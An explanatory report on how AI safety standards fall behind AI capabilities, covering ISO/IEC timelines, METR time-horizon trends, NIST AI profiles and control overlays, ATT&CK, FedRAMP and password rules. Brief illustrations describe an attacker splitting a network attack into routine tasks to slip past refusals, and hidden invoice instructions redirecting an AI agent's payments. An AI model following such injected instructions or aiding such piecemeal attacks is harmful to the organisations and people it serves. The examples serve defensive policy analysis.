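# Keeping safety standards current when AI capabilities outpace revision cycles

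## Why do safety standards fall behind the technology they cover?

A safety standard is a technical document in which experts and interested parties agree what people should do, or what a product should achieve, to keep a risk acceptably low. Standards cover lifts, pacemakers, office network security and, more recently, AI risk management. A committee usually takes about three years to write one and then doesn't revise it for several more. That pace suits lifts much better than AI, because the abilities of AI systems can grow several-fold within months, and the systems on the market when a standard is published may differ a good deal from the ones its writers had in mind.

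Safety standards were falling behind technology before AI. Cybersecurity agencies and medical device regulators faced this problem years ago and developed ways to change one requirement without reopening the whole agreement around it. Judging those methods requires knowing what kinds of rules exist, which steps in writing them take the most time, and which parts of a rule go out of date.

### Laws, regulations, standards and guidance

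Legislatures pass laws, and agencies issue regulations using powers that a law gives them. Both are binding. The US Clean Air Act, for example, is a law that requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect people's health from polluted air. The EPA's limits for six pollutants, including carbon monoxide and particulate matter, are regulations. In 1977 Congress added a duty to review the science behind these limits every five years, which *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes as a last-minute detail.

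Committees write standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, have issued one on AI risk management. Guidance is a regulator's published view of how to meet a legal duty, such as the EPA's advice to US states on drawing up clean-air plans, and is not binding by itself. Some binding rules are also called standards, including the EPA's limits known as the "National Ambient Air Quality Standards".

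A law can require adequate safeguards but rely on a standard to define "adequate." The legal duty then becomes outdated when the standard does, or is delayed until the standard is ready. The EU, for example, postponed its rules for high-risk AI because European standards were late.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The joint ISO/IEC Directives (2026) set out the procedure. On October 5, 2026, they became the first single set of rules for both organisations. The voting times below come mostly from Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a course for committee members that predates the new edition.

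1. Proposal. Members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start, normally over twelve weeks. ISO asks for a simple majority and for at least five members who will supply experts.
2. Working draft. A working group of experts writes a text and argues until its members agree.
3. Committee draft. National members of the committee comment, by default over eight weeks. The committee can skip this stage.
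4. Enquiry. The draft goes to all national members, who get eight weeks to translate it and twelve to vote. ISO (2026) requires approval from at least 75% of those voting.
5. Approval. A final draft faces an eight-week vote with the same 75% bar. Committees skip it by default.
6. Publication.

In a notice to its committees, ISO (2026) gave every project 36 months to reach approval, with one possible extension of up to twelve months for an international standard. ISO automatically cancels a project that misses this limit. According to the Japanese standards bodies JISC/JSA (2026), which quote the new rules, ISO also cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit.

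However, the clock starts only once members have approved the proposal, according to a planner that ISO made for its committees under the older rules. Before that, a topic can spend up to 24 months as a "preliminary work item". Two years of preliminary work, a three-month vote, 36 months of drafting and a full extension add up to more than six years before the final vote. Few projects will use all of that time, but four to five years is not unusual. The AI risk management standard took that long, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers that far too long.

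Voting is the smaller part of the delay. Of the roughly 156 weeks in the 36-month limit, the committee and enquiry stages use 28 for translation and ballots. Most of the rest goes on writing, meeting and answering comments, which experts typically fit around other jobs. But even a proposal that arrived with a text that needed no changes would take about 44 weeks, or ten months. That assumes the proposal vote is cut to eight weeks and both optional stages are skipped. Translation and enquiry would still take 20 weeks and, on the older planner's figures, proofs and publication would take about 16 more.

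ISO has long asked its committees to review each published standard at least every five years and confirm, revise, amend or withdraw it. From May 2027, "stability dates" will replace this fixed cycle, and each committee will plan its own reviews. A revision is a new project. The AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* notes that it too must pass an acceptance step, although Standards Norway's course says that a committee resolution is enough. A committee may start a revision before the review is due, but the schedule doesn't require it to. If an important change in the technology comes a month after publication, and the committee waits for the five-year review and then uses its full 36 months, the update lag (the time until a changed requirement applies) is about eight years.

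The slow procedure exists to protect six principles that the World Trade Organization has set for international standards, among them openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus. A document that meets them has a special status under world trade rules. A regulator in a small country can rely on the text without suspecting that a few large companies wrote it for themselves, because its own national body could read the draft in translation, object, and get an answer. The working group also includes people who build the technology, and few ministries could hire them.

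ISO and IEC already publish lighter documents, such as technical specifications, which are faster to produce because they need less agreement, but which also carry less authority. The 2026 deadlines may push committees toward such documents. A long-time member of the joint ISO/IEC committee on information security, writing in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, expects the deadlines to affect both how people plan the work and "the nature of the standards produced".

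### The parts of a requirement age at different speeds

It is too crude to call a whole standard out of date. Most safety requirements contain up to five parts, and time treats them differently. Take an invented example:

> A company that offers an AI system to the public shall prevent it from giving real help to anyone attacking a computer network. The company shall train the system to refuse such requests. The system shall refuse at least 99% of the 500 requests in Annex B, which cover the attack techniques in Annex C.

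| Part | In the example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No real help to network attackers | A change in what society wants to prevent |
| Method | Training the system to refuse | A better safeguard, or a reliable way round refusals |
| Numerical threshold | 99% | More users, or help that does more damage each time |
| Test | The 500 requests in Annex B | Developers learning the answers, or a new way of using the product |
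| List of known threats | The techniques in Annex C | Every new technique |

When the standard is published, its test gives buyers useful information. Developers then read Annex B and train on it, not necessarily to cheat, since published text tends to end up in training data. When the committee wrote the requirement, people typed questions and got answers. Three years later, the system carries out long jobs by itself, and an attacker gives it forty routine tasks, such as mapping a network, summarising a configuration file, and writing a script that logs in and copies a folder. None of these tasks resembles anything in Annex B, so the system helps with the attack even though it refuses 99.8% of the annex's questions and passes the test. Although the standard's stated goal needs no edits, the test now measures whether a system recognises 500 old questions.

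The threshold has also become less protective, though less noticeably. If ten times as many people make harmful requests, a 1% failure rate lets through ten times as many requests.

The American limits on particulate matter have been meant to protect health for decades, but the EPA has changed what it measures. McCray and colleagues describe how the agency began with total suspended particulates, which include the particles in visible black smoke. Studies then tied the harm mainly to smaller particles, and the EPA moved its limit to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. Under the original measure, a city could have met the limit by cleaning up its smoke while leaving much of the dangerous fraction in the air.

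The details that make a safety requirement checkable also go out of date, and for AI they do so quickly. A standard that contained only goals would hardly ever go out of date, but an auditor could not check whether a goal such as "prevent real help to attackers" had been met. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) notes that the best systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, in less than a year. It uses this to explain why the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence backed by 30 countries, needed an early update. Yearly editions were too slow even though the report does not go through an ISO ballot.

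### Ten doublings in one drafting period

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, offers a way to quantify the mismatch. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

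At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 36-month standards project spans 10 doublings, which is growth by a factor of 1,024 (2^10). If the trend held, a committee that began when AI could manage one-hour tasks would finish when it could manage tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. The twelve-week enquiry vote alone lasts three quarters of a doubling period. Even the 44-week minimum, which includes no drafting time, allows growth by a factor of seven.

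That projection depends heavily on the trend holding. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which yields a factor of 35 over 36 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that different treatments of the human timings shift the doubling time by less than 10%. But errors compound, so changing a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% either way spreads the 36-month factor from about 545 to about 2,200. Single measurements are even less certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for one model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

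Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. A horizon 1,024 times longer therefore does not mean that a system is 1,024 times better. For an AI system, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

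The measure also covers only one kind of ability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks behind its long-running chart come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can score the results, while ordinary work is messier. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. They designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

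A time horizon doesn't measure risk, which depends on who can use a system, what safeguards surround it, how well potential victims defend themselves and what an attacker wants. The calculation still supports the narrower conclusion that a test with a fixed level of difficulty is unlikely to mean the same thing at the end of an edition's preparation as at the start. Even if we assume the slower, seven-month doubling time and divide the resulting growth by ten, task length more than triples in that period.

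### The pacing problem and planned adaptation

Legal scholars called this lag the "pacing problem" before modern AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that it occurs when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". "The Pacing Problem" is also the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The two broad ways to close such a gap are to slow the technology down or to make the rules quicker to change.

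McCray and colleagues looked at how often US regulators had practised "planned adaptation". They use the term for programmes in which regulators both commit in advance to re-examine an existing policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence in time for that re-examination.

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their old rules. McCray and colleagues collected 32 federal initiatives that supposedly did so, most of them in health, safety and the environment, and checked whether each had actually happened and had changed anything of substance. More than half failed that test. Six were promises of a review every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept one. Some other programmes changed rules without learning anything new, while others produced knowledge that did not lead to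 changes. For example, the highway safety agency produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

Five of the 32 cases were left: the EPA's air limits, aircraft safety (where an independent board investigates accidents), the monitoring of medicines after approval, and two sets of nutrition recommendations, one for people and one for animals. This is not a success rate for American regulation, because the researchers found their cases by asking around. They called the survey preliminary and thought that others might turn up. Still, five is a small number given that they were looking for good examples.

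Agencies rarely update their rules, and they have respectable reasons not to. It is hard to enforce a rule that may soon change, a regulator that reverses itself looks weak, and agencies have little money even for new rules. Companies may also prefer a mediocre rule they can plan around to a better one that keeps changing. In the five cases that did work, the push came from outside the agency, often from Congress, and the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided on the rule.

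Even legally required reviews can run late. The EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadline for reviewing air quality standards, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. But it did complete reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. A legal duty that outsiders could enforce slowly produced revisions, where voluntary promises had produced no visible ones. The harder question for AI is how often to require reviews, since at the recent pace measured by METR, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would double more than sixteen times in five years.

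### Ways to update a rule, and what counts as success

The main alternatives to rewriting a whole standard are these:

- A profile selects and ranks the outcomes of a general framework for one sector, technology or use.
- An overlay spells out every change to a baseline of security controls (single safeguards, such as limiting each user's access rights) for one kind of system.
- A living document is one that its owner undertakes to revise continually or at short intervals.
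- A dynamic reference ties a duty to another document or list "as updated", such as the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps, so that the duty changes when the list does.
- A scheduled phase-out names the date after which an old method no longer counts.
- A predetermined change control plan, which a regulator approves together with a medical device, lets the maker carry out listed future changes without a new application.
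- A delegated update is a change by a body that received the power in advance, so that no legislature has to pass a new law.
- A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's own published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards, which the developer can rewrite whenever it likes.

Most of these replace some parts of a requirement and leave others unchanged. A dynamic reference would have kept Annex C of the invented example current, but not the 500 questions in Annex B. Speed is also a poor measure of success, because an owner can update a document every month without improving it. A better measure is whether a requirement stays meaningful, which means that it addresses the current risk, somebody can check whether an organisation meets it, and it changes what organisations do.

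After three years, the hypothetical requirement misses the current risk, because attackers now give AI systems tasks to carry out instead of asking them questions. The requirement is still very easy to check. It also influences developers, but it leads them to spend their time improving their results on Annex B.

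## How do profiles and overlays fit an old framework to a new technology?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency, publishes two documents that many security teams work from. Its Cybersecurity Framework lists about a hundred results an organisation should achieve, and its control catalogue, SP 800-53, lists more than a thousand specific safeguards. NIST first wrote both long before companies began handing work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It is now adapting both to AI by adding profiles to the framework and overlays to the catalogue.

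### The framework's three layers

NIST published the framework in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and revised it in 2018 and 2024. Its core is a list of outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under "protect", for instance, outcome PR.AA-01 is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. The outcome doesn't specify a method, such as passwords or fingerprint readers, so it still applies when people adopt a new way of logging in. The 2014 edition had nearly the same outcome, but only for devices and users. The 2024 wording adds services, meaning software that acts without a person at the keyboard, so it covers AI agents without further edits.

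Each outcome has "informative references", which point to detailed documents on how to achieve it. The references for PR.AA-01 include controls from SP 800-53. NIST keeps the references for the 2024 edition online, where it can add a new document without reissuing the core.

Profiles build on an existing framework. A company can write one for itself to compare what it does now with what it wants to do. A "community profile" serves a whole sector or technology, and NIST has made them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others.

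The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI affects the framework's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attackers who use AI. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each area, with a few sentences of advice. In a sample from NIST's slides for outside experts, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), outcome PR.AA-01 has priority 1 for securing AI systems because an AI system may need its own account so that the organisation can trace what it did. The same outcome has priority 2 for defence, where AI might spot stolen credentials that older rules would miss.

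AI often changes nothing, and in those cases the preliminary draft uses the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives the example of encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

### Baselines, tailoring and overlays

Organisations are meant to customise the current revision of the catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), and nobody applies all of it. An organisation starts from one of three baselines (low, moderate or high), depending on how much damage a security failure would do. The moderate baseline, for systems whose failure would have serious effects, includes fewer than 300 of the controls and their "enhancements" (optional stronger versions).

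The organisation then tailors the baseline to its own system. It can:

- add a control that the baseline leaves out;
- remove one that makes no sense for the system;
- set a parameter, which means filling in a blank, such as how often to scan for weaknesses;
- supplement a control with advice on how to apply it.

It can also modify the wording of the control. An overlay records these changes so that other organisations can reuse them. Anyone can write an overlay, and NIST runs a public repository of overlays from other organisations, which it offers without warranty.

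For AI, NIST (2026) has planned a volume on method and four volumes of overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The overlays are meant for organisations that already run a security programme and have applied the moderate baseline, so each one covers only what AI changes. Auditors can also reuse their existing procedures for assessing SP 800-53 controls.

### Least privilege for an AI agent

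Control AC-06, "Least Privilege", limits each user, and each program acting for a user, to the access needed for the job. Suppose a company's AI agent reads suppliers' emails, matches invoices to orders and prepares payments. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. If the agent has an accountant's full access, it can change the supplier's bank details and release the money. If it can only read orders and draft payments, it may still draft the fraudulent payment, but an employee has to approve the transfer.

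NIST hasn't published overlay text for agents. It has drafted text on least privilege for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications, and that text mentions agents. It has also proposed wording on agents for the Cyber AI Profile. The table combines these two texts with invented examples.

| Step | What it would mean for the invoice agent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the baseline | AC-06 already applies, because it is in the moderate baseline | NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI |
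| Supplement | Least privilege covers non-human identities, including AI agents, throughout the system's life | NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI |
| Supplement | The agent has unique, traceable credentials and narrow access to data, models, tools and connections to other software | NIST's proposal for the Cyber AI Profile |
| Set a parameter | The company reviews the agent's access rights every week, and whenever it changes the model or its tools | Illustration, filling a blank in an enhancement of AC-06 |
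| Add | The agent never runs with more rights than the employee it works for | Illustration, using an enhancement that no baseline includes |
| Remove | The automatic screen lock doesn't apply, because the agent has no screen | Illustration |

An auditor could check the weekly review by asking for its records, and could check the limit on rights by comparing two lists of permissions. NIST's own text is harder to check because it is mostly advice.

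The same is true of the rest of NIST's draft. NIST worked out eleven controls as samples. Six of them are additions to the moderate baseline, which is a real change. But for ten of the eleven, NIST tailored only the discussion that accompanies the control. For vulnerability scanning, it also specified when to scan: when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals the organisation chooses. It didn't change the requirement in any of the eleven. NIST called the list incomplete and named nearly fifty more candidates, so the finished overlay may be stricter. So far, NIST has mainly explained how to read old rules in a new setting. That helps a security team that isn't sure whether a "user" can be software, but it gives an auditor little new to test.

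Someone also has to keep the layers consistent with each other. In the slides, NIST put its proposed least-privilege wording for agents under PR.AA-01 and listed fourteen SP 800-53 controls as example references. AC-06, the least-privilege control, isn't among them because the framework covers least privilege under a different outcome, PR.AA-05. A reader who followed only the listed references would miss it.

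### How fast the mechanism ran for AI

| Project | First public step | Latest published text |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Presidential order, October 2023 | Final version, July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper, February 2025 | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | Concept paper, August 2025 | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Critical infrastructure profile | Concept note, April 2026 | The concept note |

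The Generative AI Profile is the only one of the four that NIST has finished. It belongs to a different framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to handling the harms of AI in general. NIST published that framework in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, and took another 18 months to add a profile for systems like ChatGPT. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to produce the profile, and NIST published it on the last day. The profile names twelve risks, including confident false answers and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions.

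The later projects have had targets but no such deadline, and the overlays have repeatedly missed theirs. Martin Stanley, an AI and cybersecurity researcher at NIST, said in June 2025 that an overlay would come within six months to a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands*. NIST then aimed for a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved that target to between April and June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the predictive overlay in the summer and the one for agents by early autumn, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

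NIST does not appear to have released a full draft overlay. In early December 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only the concept paper, the annotated outline and a change of name. The project was called COSAiS ("Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems") until October, when it became COSIS after an executive order required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

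Nearly sixteen months have passed since the concept paper. A six-week government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 explains some of the delay, but far from all of it. At the recent pace measured by METR, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have grown about twentyfold over those sixteen months.

NIST is also revising its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which the overlays rely on. Each tailored control refers to attacks by their number in the 2025 edition. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. Comments close on December 18. The overlays' controls will presumably have to be matched to the new list, and perhaps some added.

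The Cyber AI Profile has also been delayed. When NIST released the preliminary draft, it planned to issue the next formal stage, an "initial public draft", during 2026, and in May Pillitteri expected it that summer. In November, nine months after comments had closed, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the renamed project page, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The slides from May show a third public workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

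Work on the profile for critical infrastructure has barely begun. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) invited infrastructure operators to send in examples, problems and gaps in existing guidance. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to cover uses such as AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits. NIST is also revising the AI Risk Management Framework, on which the profile is based.

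According to Washington Technology, Pillitteri said that NIST's standards can't keep pace with technologies like AI, and that NIST would issue the overlays one at a time as drafts so that organisations had something to use. Companies have likewise been able to work from the preliminary version of the Cyber AI Profile since December 2025, ten months after the concept paper.

### Do profiles avoid renegotiation?

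The main argument for profiles is that they adapt a framework without revising it. The Cyber AI Profile left the framework's outcomes unchanged, so a hospital that had organised its security around the 2024 framework has not had to redo that work. More than 6,500 people joined the group that advises on the profile, and according to the NIST essay, participants felt strongly that it should build on what already existed.

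However, the profile needed its own negotiation. NIST published a concept paper, held two workshops and six working sessions, and opened the preliminary draft for 45 days of comment, receiving more than 1,400 comments. Its last complete revision of the Cybersecurity Framework took two years, from a first request for comments in February 2022 to publication in February 2024. Twenty-two months after its concept paper, the Cyber AI Profile hasn't reached the initial public draft. On this evidence, a profile saves little or no time compared with rewriting the core, but it limits the negotiation to the people who need to take part.

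AI agents are an example of how the layers are useful. Many comments on the preliminary draft asked for more about agents. NIST considered adding a separate section or a new element under every outcome, but preferred to revise the advice under the outcomes where agents matter most. If it does, it will cover a new kind of AI by editing text under existing headings, and people who know the framework will know where to look.

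Commenters found the ranking's three priority levels unclear, and in April 2026 NIST said it preferred to drop them. Priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, and a company using two profiles might find the same outcome ranked differently in each. NIST also worried that priorities could make the profile outdated, because an AI measure that is urgent today may soon be normal practice.

These are sensible reasons, but a profile is supposed to select and rank. Because the draft already covers all six functions, removing its priorities would make it closer to a commentary on the framework. It would stay current for longer, partly because it would no longer include advice on what a small security team should do first. NIST argues that the remaining advice would still help organisations set their own priorities, and points out that its profiles for satellite networks and navigation systems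 have no ranking.

The core can be useful without a profile. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for AI developers and cites the Cybersecurity Framework throughout.

### Does anyone have to follow them?

No published evidence appears to show that NIST's AI profiles have changed what organisations do. NIST reports how many people took part and how many comments they sent, but those figures measure only interest. Useful evidence would compare, for example, the access rights companies gave their AI agents before and after adopting a profile. It is too early to ask whether the overlays have changed what organisations do.

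A fair objection is that voluntary profiles and overlays can pile up without binding anyone. A company that uses AI agents could soon have two NIST frameworks, three profiles and several overlays to read. NIST states that organisations don't have to use the overlays and may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them, so a company that has no intention of limiting its agents' access can read all of these documents without changing what it does.

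Regulators and contracts can turn voluntary documents into duties, and this has happened for the older layers. Federal rules require US agencies to apply SP 800-53 baselines to their systems, and a 2017 executive order required them to use the Cybersecurity Framework. Defense Department contracts require suppliers that hold sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from the moderate baseline. Sheh and Stanley similarly want critical infrastructure operators to use the profile to tell their developers and suppliers what they require of AI systems. A power company could write such requirements into a purchase contract.

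At least one AI profile already has some legal weight. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to follow the profile, though the law doesn't require them to.

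Contracts can also keep an older version of a standard in force. The Defense Department's standard clause required suppliers to follow whichever version of SP 800-171 was current when the department invited bids. In May 2024, days before NIST published a new revision, the department changed the clause to require the existing version, because suppliers and assessors needed time to prepare.

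## What makes a living document actually change?

NIST called its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* a living document when it published the framework in January 2023, but it made only a modest commitment to updating it. NIST undertook to review the content "regularly" to see whether an update was appropriate, and expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. It also prepared a numbering system for minor revisions (1.1, 1.2 and so on) and a table to record each change.

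Nearly four years later, the current version is still 1.0. NIST hasn't broken a promise, because 2028 has yet to come and a review doesn't have to lead to an update. NIST says on its project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, that it is revising the text. The only reason it has given is an instruction in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST repeats that instruction in a notice above the online copy of its *Executive Summary* (2023), but the notice gives no publication date for the revision and lists no other planned change.

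NIST responded to chatbots, and then to AI agents, by writing profiles alongside the framework. It reopened the framework itself because of a change of government. An elected government can reasonably decide which harms its agencies should worry about. But none of the three deletions would make the framework a better guide to current AI systems, and companies shouldn't assume that a future version 1.1 means NIST has reconsidered the technology.

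The White House plan also set no deadline, and more than sixteen months have passed without a revised text. Deleting references takes little time, so NIST may be making a larger revision.

### Patching the control catalogue

NIST has moved much faster with SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. In 2023, suspected Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and break into the unclassified email of several federal officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST told Federal News Network that the problem went beyond one company and that NIST had found a gap in its catalogue.

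NIST had historically allowed 30, 60 or 90 days for comments on its guidelines. For release 5.1.1 of its control catalogue, it allowed two weeks, from October 17 to 31, and issued the release on November 7 (NIST, 2023). The release added one control and three enhancements for protecting signing keys and checking access tokens. It was the catalogue's first "patch release", a label that NIST, in its own question-and-answer sheet, reserved for minor changes that leave the technical content alone.

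NIST issued release 5.2.0 of SP 800-53 in response to a June 2025 presidential order on software updates, which MeriTalk reports set a deadline of September 2. *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), the page where NIST logs each step, lists the draft on July 22, the end of comments on August 5 and the final release on August 27. NIST added a control on designing systems to survive an attack, and two enhancements on using a common format for security logs and finding out why a software update went wrong. It also revised one enhancement and expanded the explanations of six other entries.

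In both cases NIST had a specific problem and edited only the relevant entries, and in 2025 it also had a deadline. The group that produced release 5.2.0 in five weeks still has no full draft of its AI overlays, so a fast revision procedure helps mainly when the edit is small.

However, NIST left the baselines unchanged both times, and federal agencies have to apply only the baselines, not the whole catalogue. An agency could read about the stolen key and the new control written because of it, and change nothing. NIST (2023) even told organisations that they could defer the changes in that year's patch. That probably explains some of the speed, since few people will oppose a control that nobody has to adopt. NIST updated the catalogue within a few months of the threat, but the update has not yet changed what an organisation does if it follows only the baseline.

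### ATT&CK's two releases a year

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods that real attackers have used against computer networks. Security teams use it to check which of those methods they could detect. Version 1.0 appeared in January 2018. Releases were irregular at first, but MITRE's *Version History* lists one every April and October from 2021 on. MITRE has issued eight main versions of ATT&CK since NIST published the AI framework.

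MITRE's latest version, version 20, came out on October 13. According to *Updates* (2026), it added techniques in which attackers use AI or target it, along with an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE gives each technique, hacker group and piece of malicious software its own version number. It sorts changes into new entries, major and minor changes, patches, and several kinds of withdrawal, and publishes the list in formats for both people and software. A security team that monitors twenty techniques can therefore check for changes to only those twenty.

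MITRE is also willing to undo earlier decisions. In version 20 it brought back a technique for attacking phones that it had last included in version 11, four years earlier. In April it split "Defense Evasion", one of the main categories, in two. Anyone who had sorted alarms or reports under the old heading then had to re-sort them, which is a real burden even when the new headings are better.

ATT&CK is easier to keep current than a safety standard. MITRE records what attackers do and doesn't tell anyone what to do about it, so it needs evidence for a new entry but no agreement among companies that would have to pay for it. By design, MITRE adds a technique after somebody has used it, so a regulator who wanted to prevent the first serious misuse of a new AI ability would need another source.

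### FedRAMP's rulebook

Binding rules are a harder test for a living document. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government certifies cloud services for its agencies, began rebuilding its requirements in public in March 2025, with two large pilots, new terminology and many requests for comment. In its *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP conceded that this had been "an absolute barrage of changes" and at times overwhelming, and promised one last big change followed by a quiet period.

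That change was the Consolidated Rules, which FedRAMP released on June 24, 2026. Each rule is a short instruction with its own identifier, a record of changes, and a capitalized word (MUST, SHOULD or MAY) that shows how binding it is. The same text is available in a format that compliance software can load. FedRAMP uses numbered public notices to announce decisions and explain how new government security directives apply, and had issued nineteen by mid-November.

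Cloud companies could adopt the rules from July 4 and must do so from January 1, 2027. But the rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities are mandatory from December 7, and many others have grace periods. According to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the last grace period ends on February 1, 2028, after which services that don't comply lose their certification. FedRAMP will support this set of rules until December 31, 2028 and finalise the next one during that year. In the meantime, it will edit the rules only to fix typos, clear up confusion or make "urgent critical updates".

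FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) has twelve entries from late June to December 1. Most are minor fixes to broken links, field names and wording. Users found many of the errors and reported them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and FedRAMP credits them by username. Two entries include larger changes than their summaries suggest. FedRAMP introduced the September 13 update as fixes to typos and grammar, but the update also moved the end of the default grace period for four rules from January to July 2027. FedRAMP described the October 8 update as "typos and convenience only", but that update also changed the requirement to provide metrics on key security indicators from MUST to SHOULD for one class of certificate.

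Both changes make things easier for cloud companies, so few of them will complain, but an agency relying on those metrics might. The agency can find the change because FedRAMP's rules required it to be logged, which is more than most standards bodies would offer, but it has to read past the summary. MITRE's fixed labels for different sizes of change would make it easier to spot.

### The password rules

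Outdated advice can survive even when its publisher keeps issuing new editions, as NIST's password rules did. In 2004 the agency issued guidelines on logging in to government systems. An appendix by Bill Burr, a NIST manager, rated passwords as stronger if they mixed capitals, digits and symbols. The guidelines measured security by the chance that an attacker would guess a password during its lifetime, which made changing passwords more often look safer. Organisations around the world came to require a symbol, a digit and a new password about every 90 days. Burr had little data to go on. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2017 that he had asked to study the real passwords on NIST's network, but the administrators had refused.

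Password expiry was meant to lock out an attacker who had already stolen a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested that idea with records from the University of North Carolina, which made people change their passwords every three months. They obtained 51,141 scrambled old passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts, with 4 to 15 successive passwords for each. After months of computing, they recovered about 60% of the passwords. This gave them 7,752 accounts for which they knew at least one password that the user had later replaced.

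They then wrote a program that started from the old password and tried the changes people typically make, such as raising a digit by one or swapping an "s" for a dollar sign. About five guesses at the login screen were enough to find the next password for 17% of the accounts. An attacker with a copy of the scrambled password file could work out 41% of the new passwords, at about three seconds each.

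The sample came from one university and leaned towards people whose passwords the researchers could crack. But the purpose of password expiry was to protect people whose old password an attacker already knew.

NIST issued new editions of its guidelines in 2011 and 2013 and kept the appendix in both. It reversed itself only in 2017, seven years after the study, when it advised that systems should not impose password composition rules or make users change passwords without evidence of a breach. The 2025 edition changed "should not" to "shall not", the term NIST uses for requirements rather than advice.

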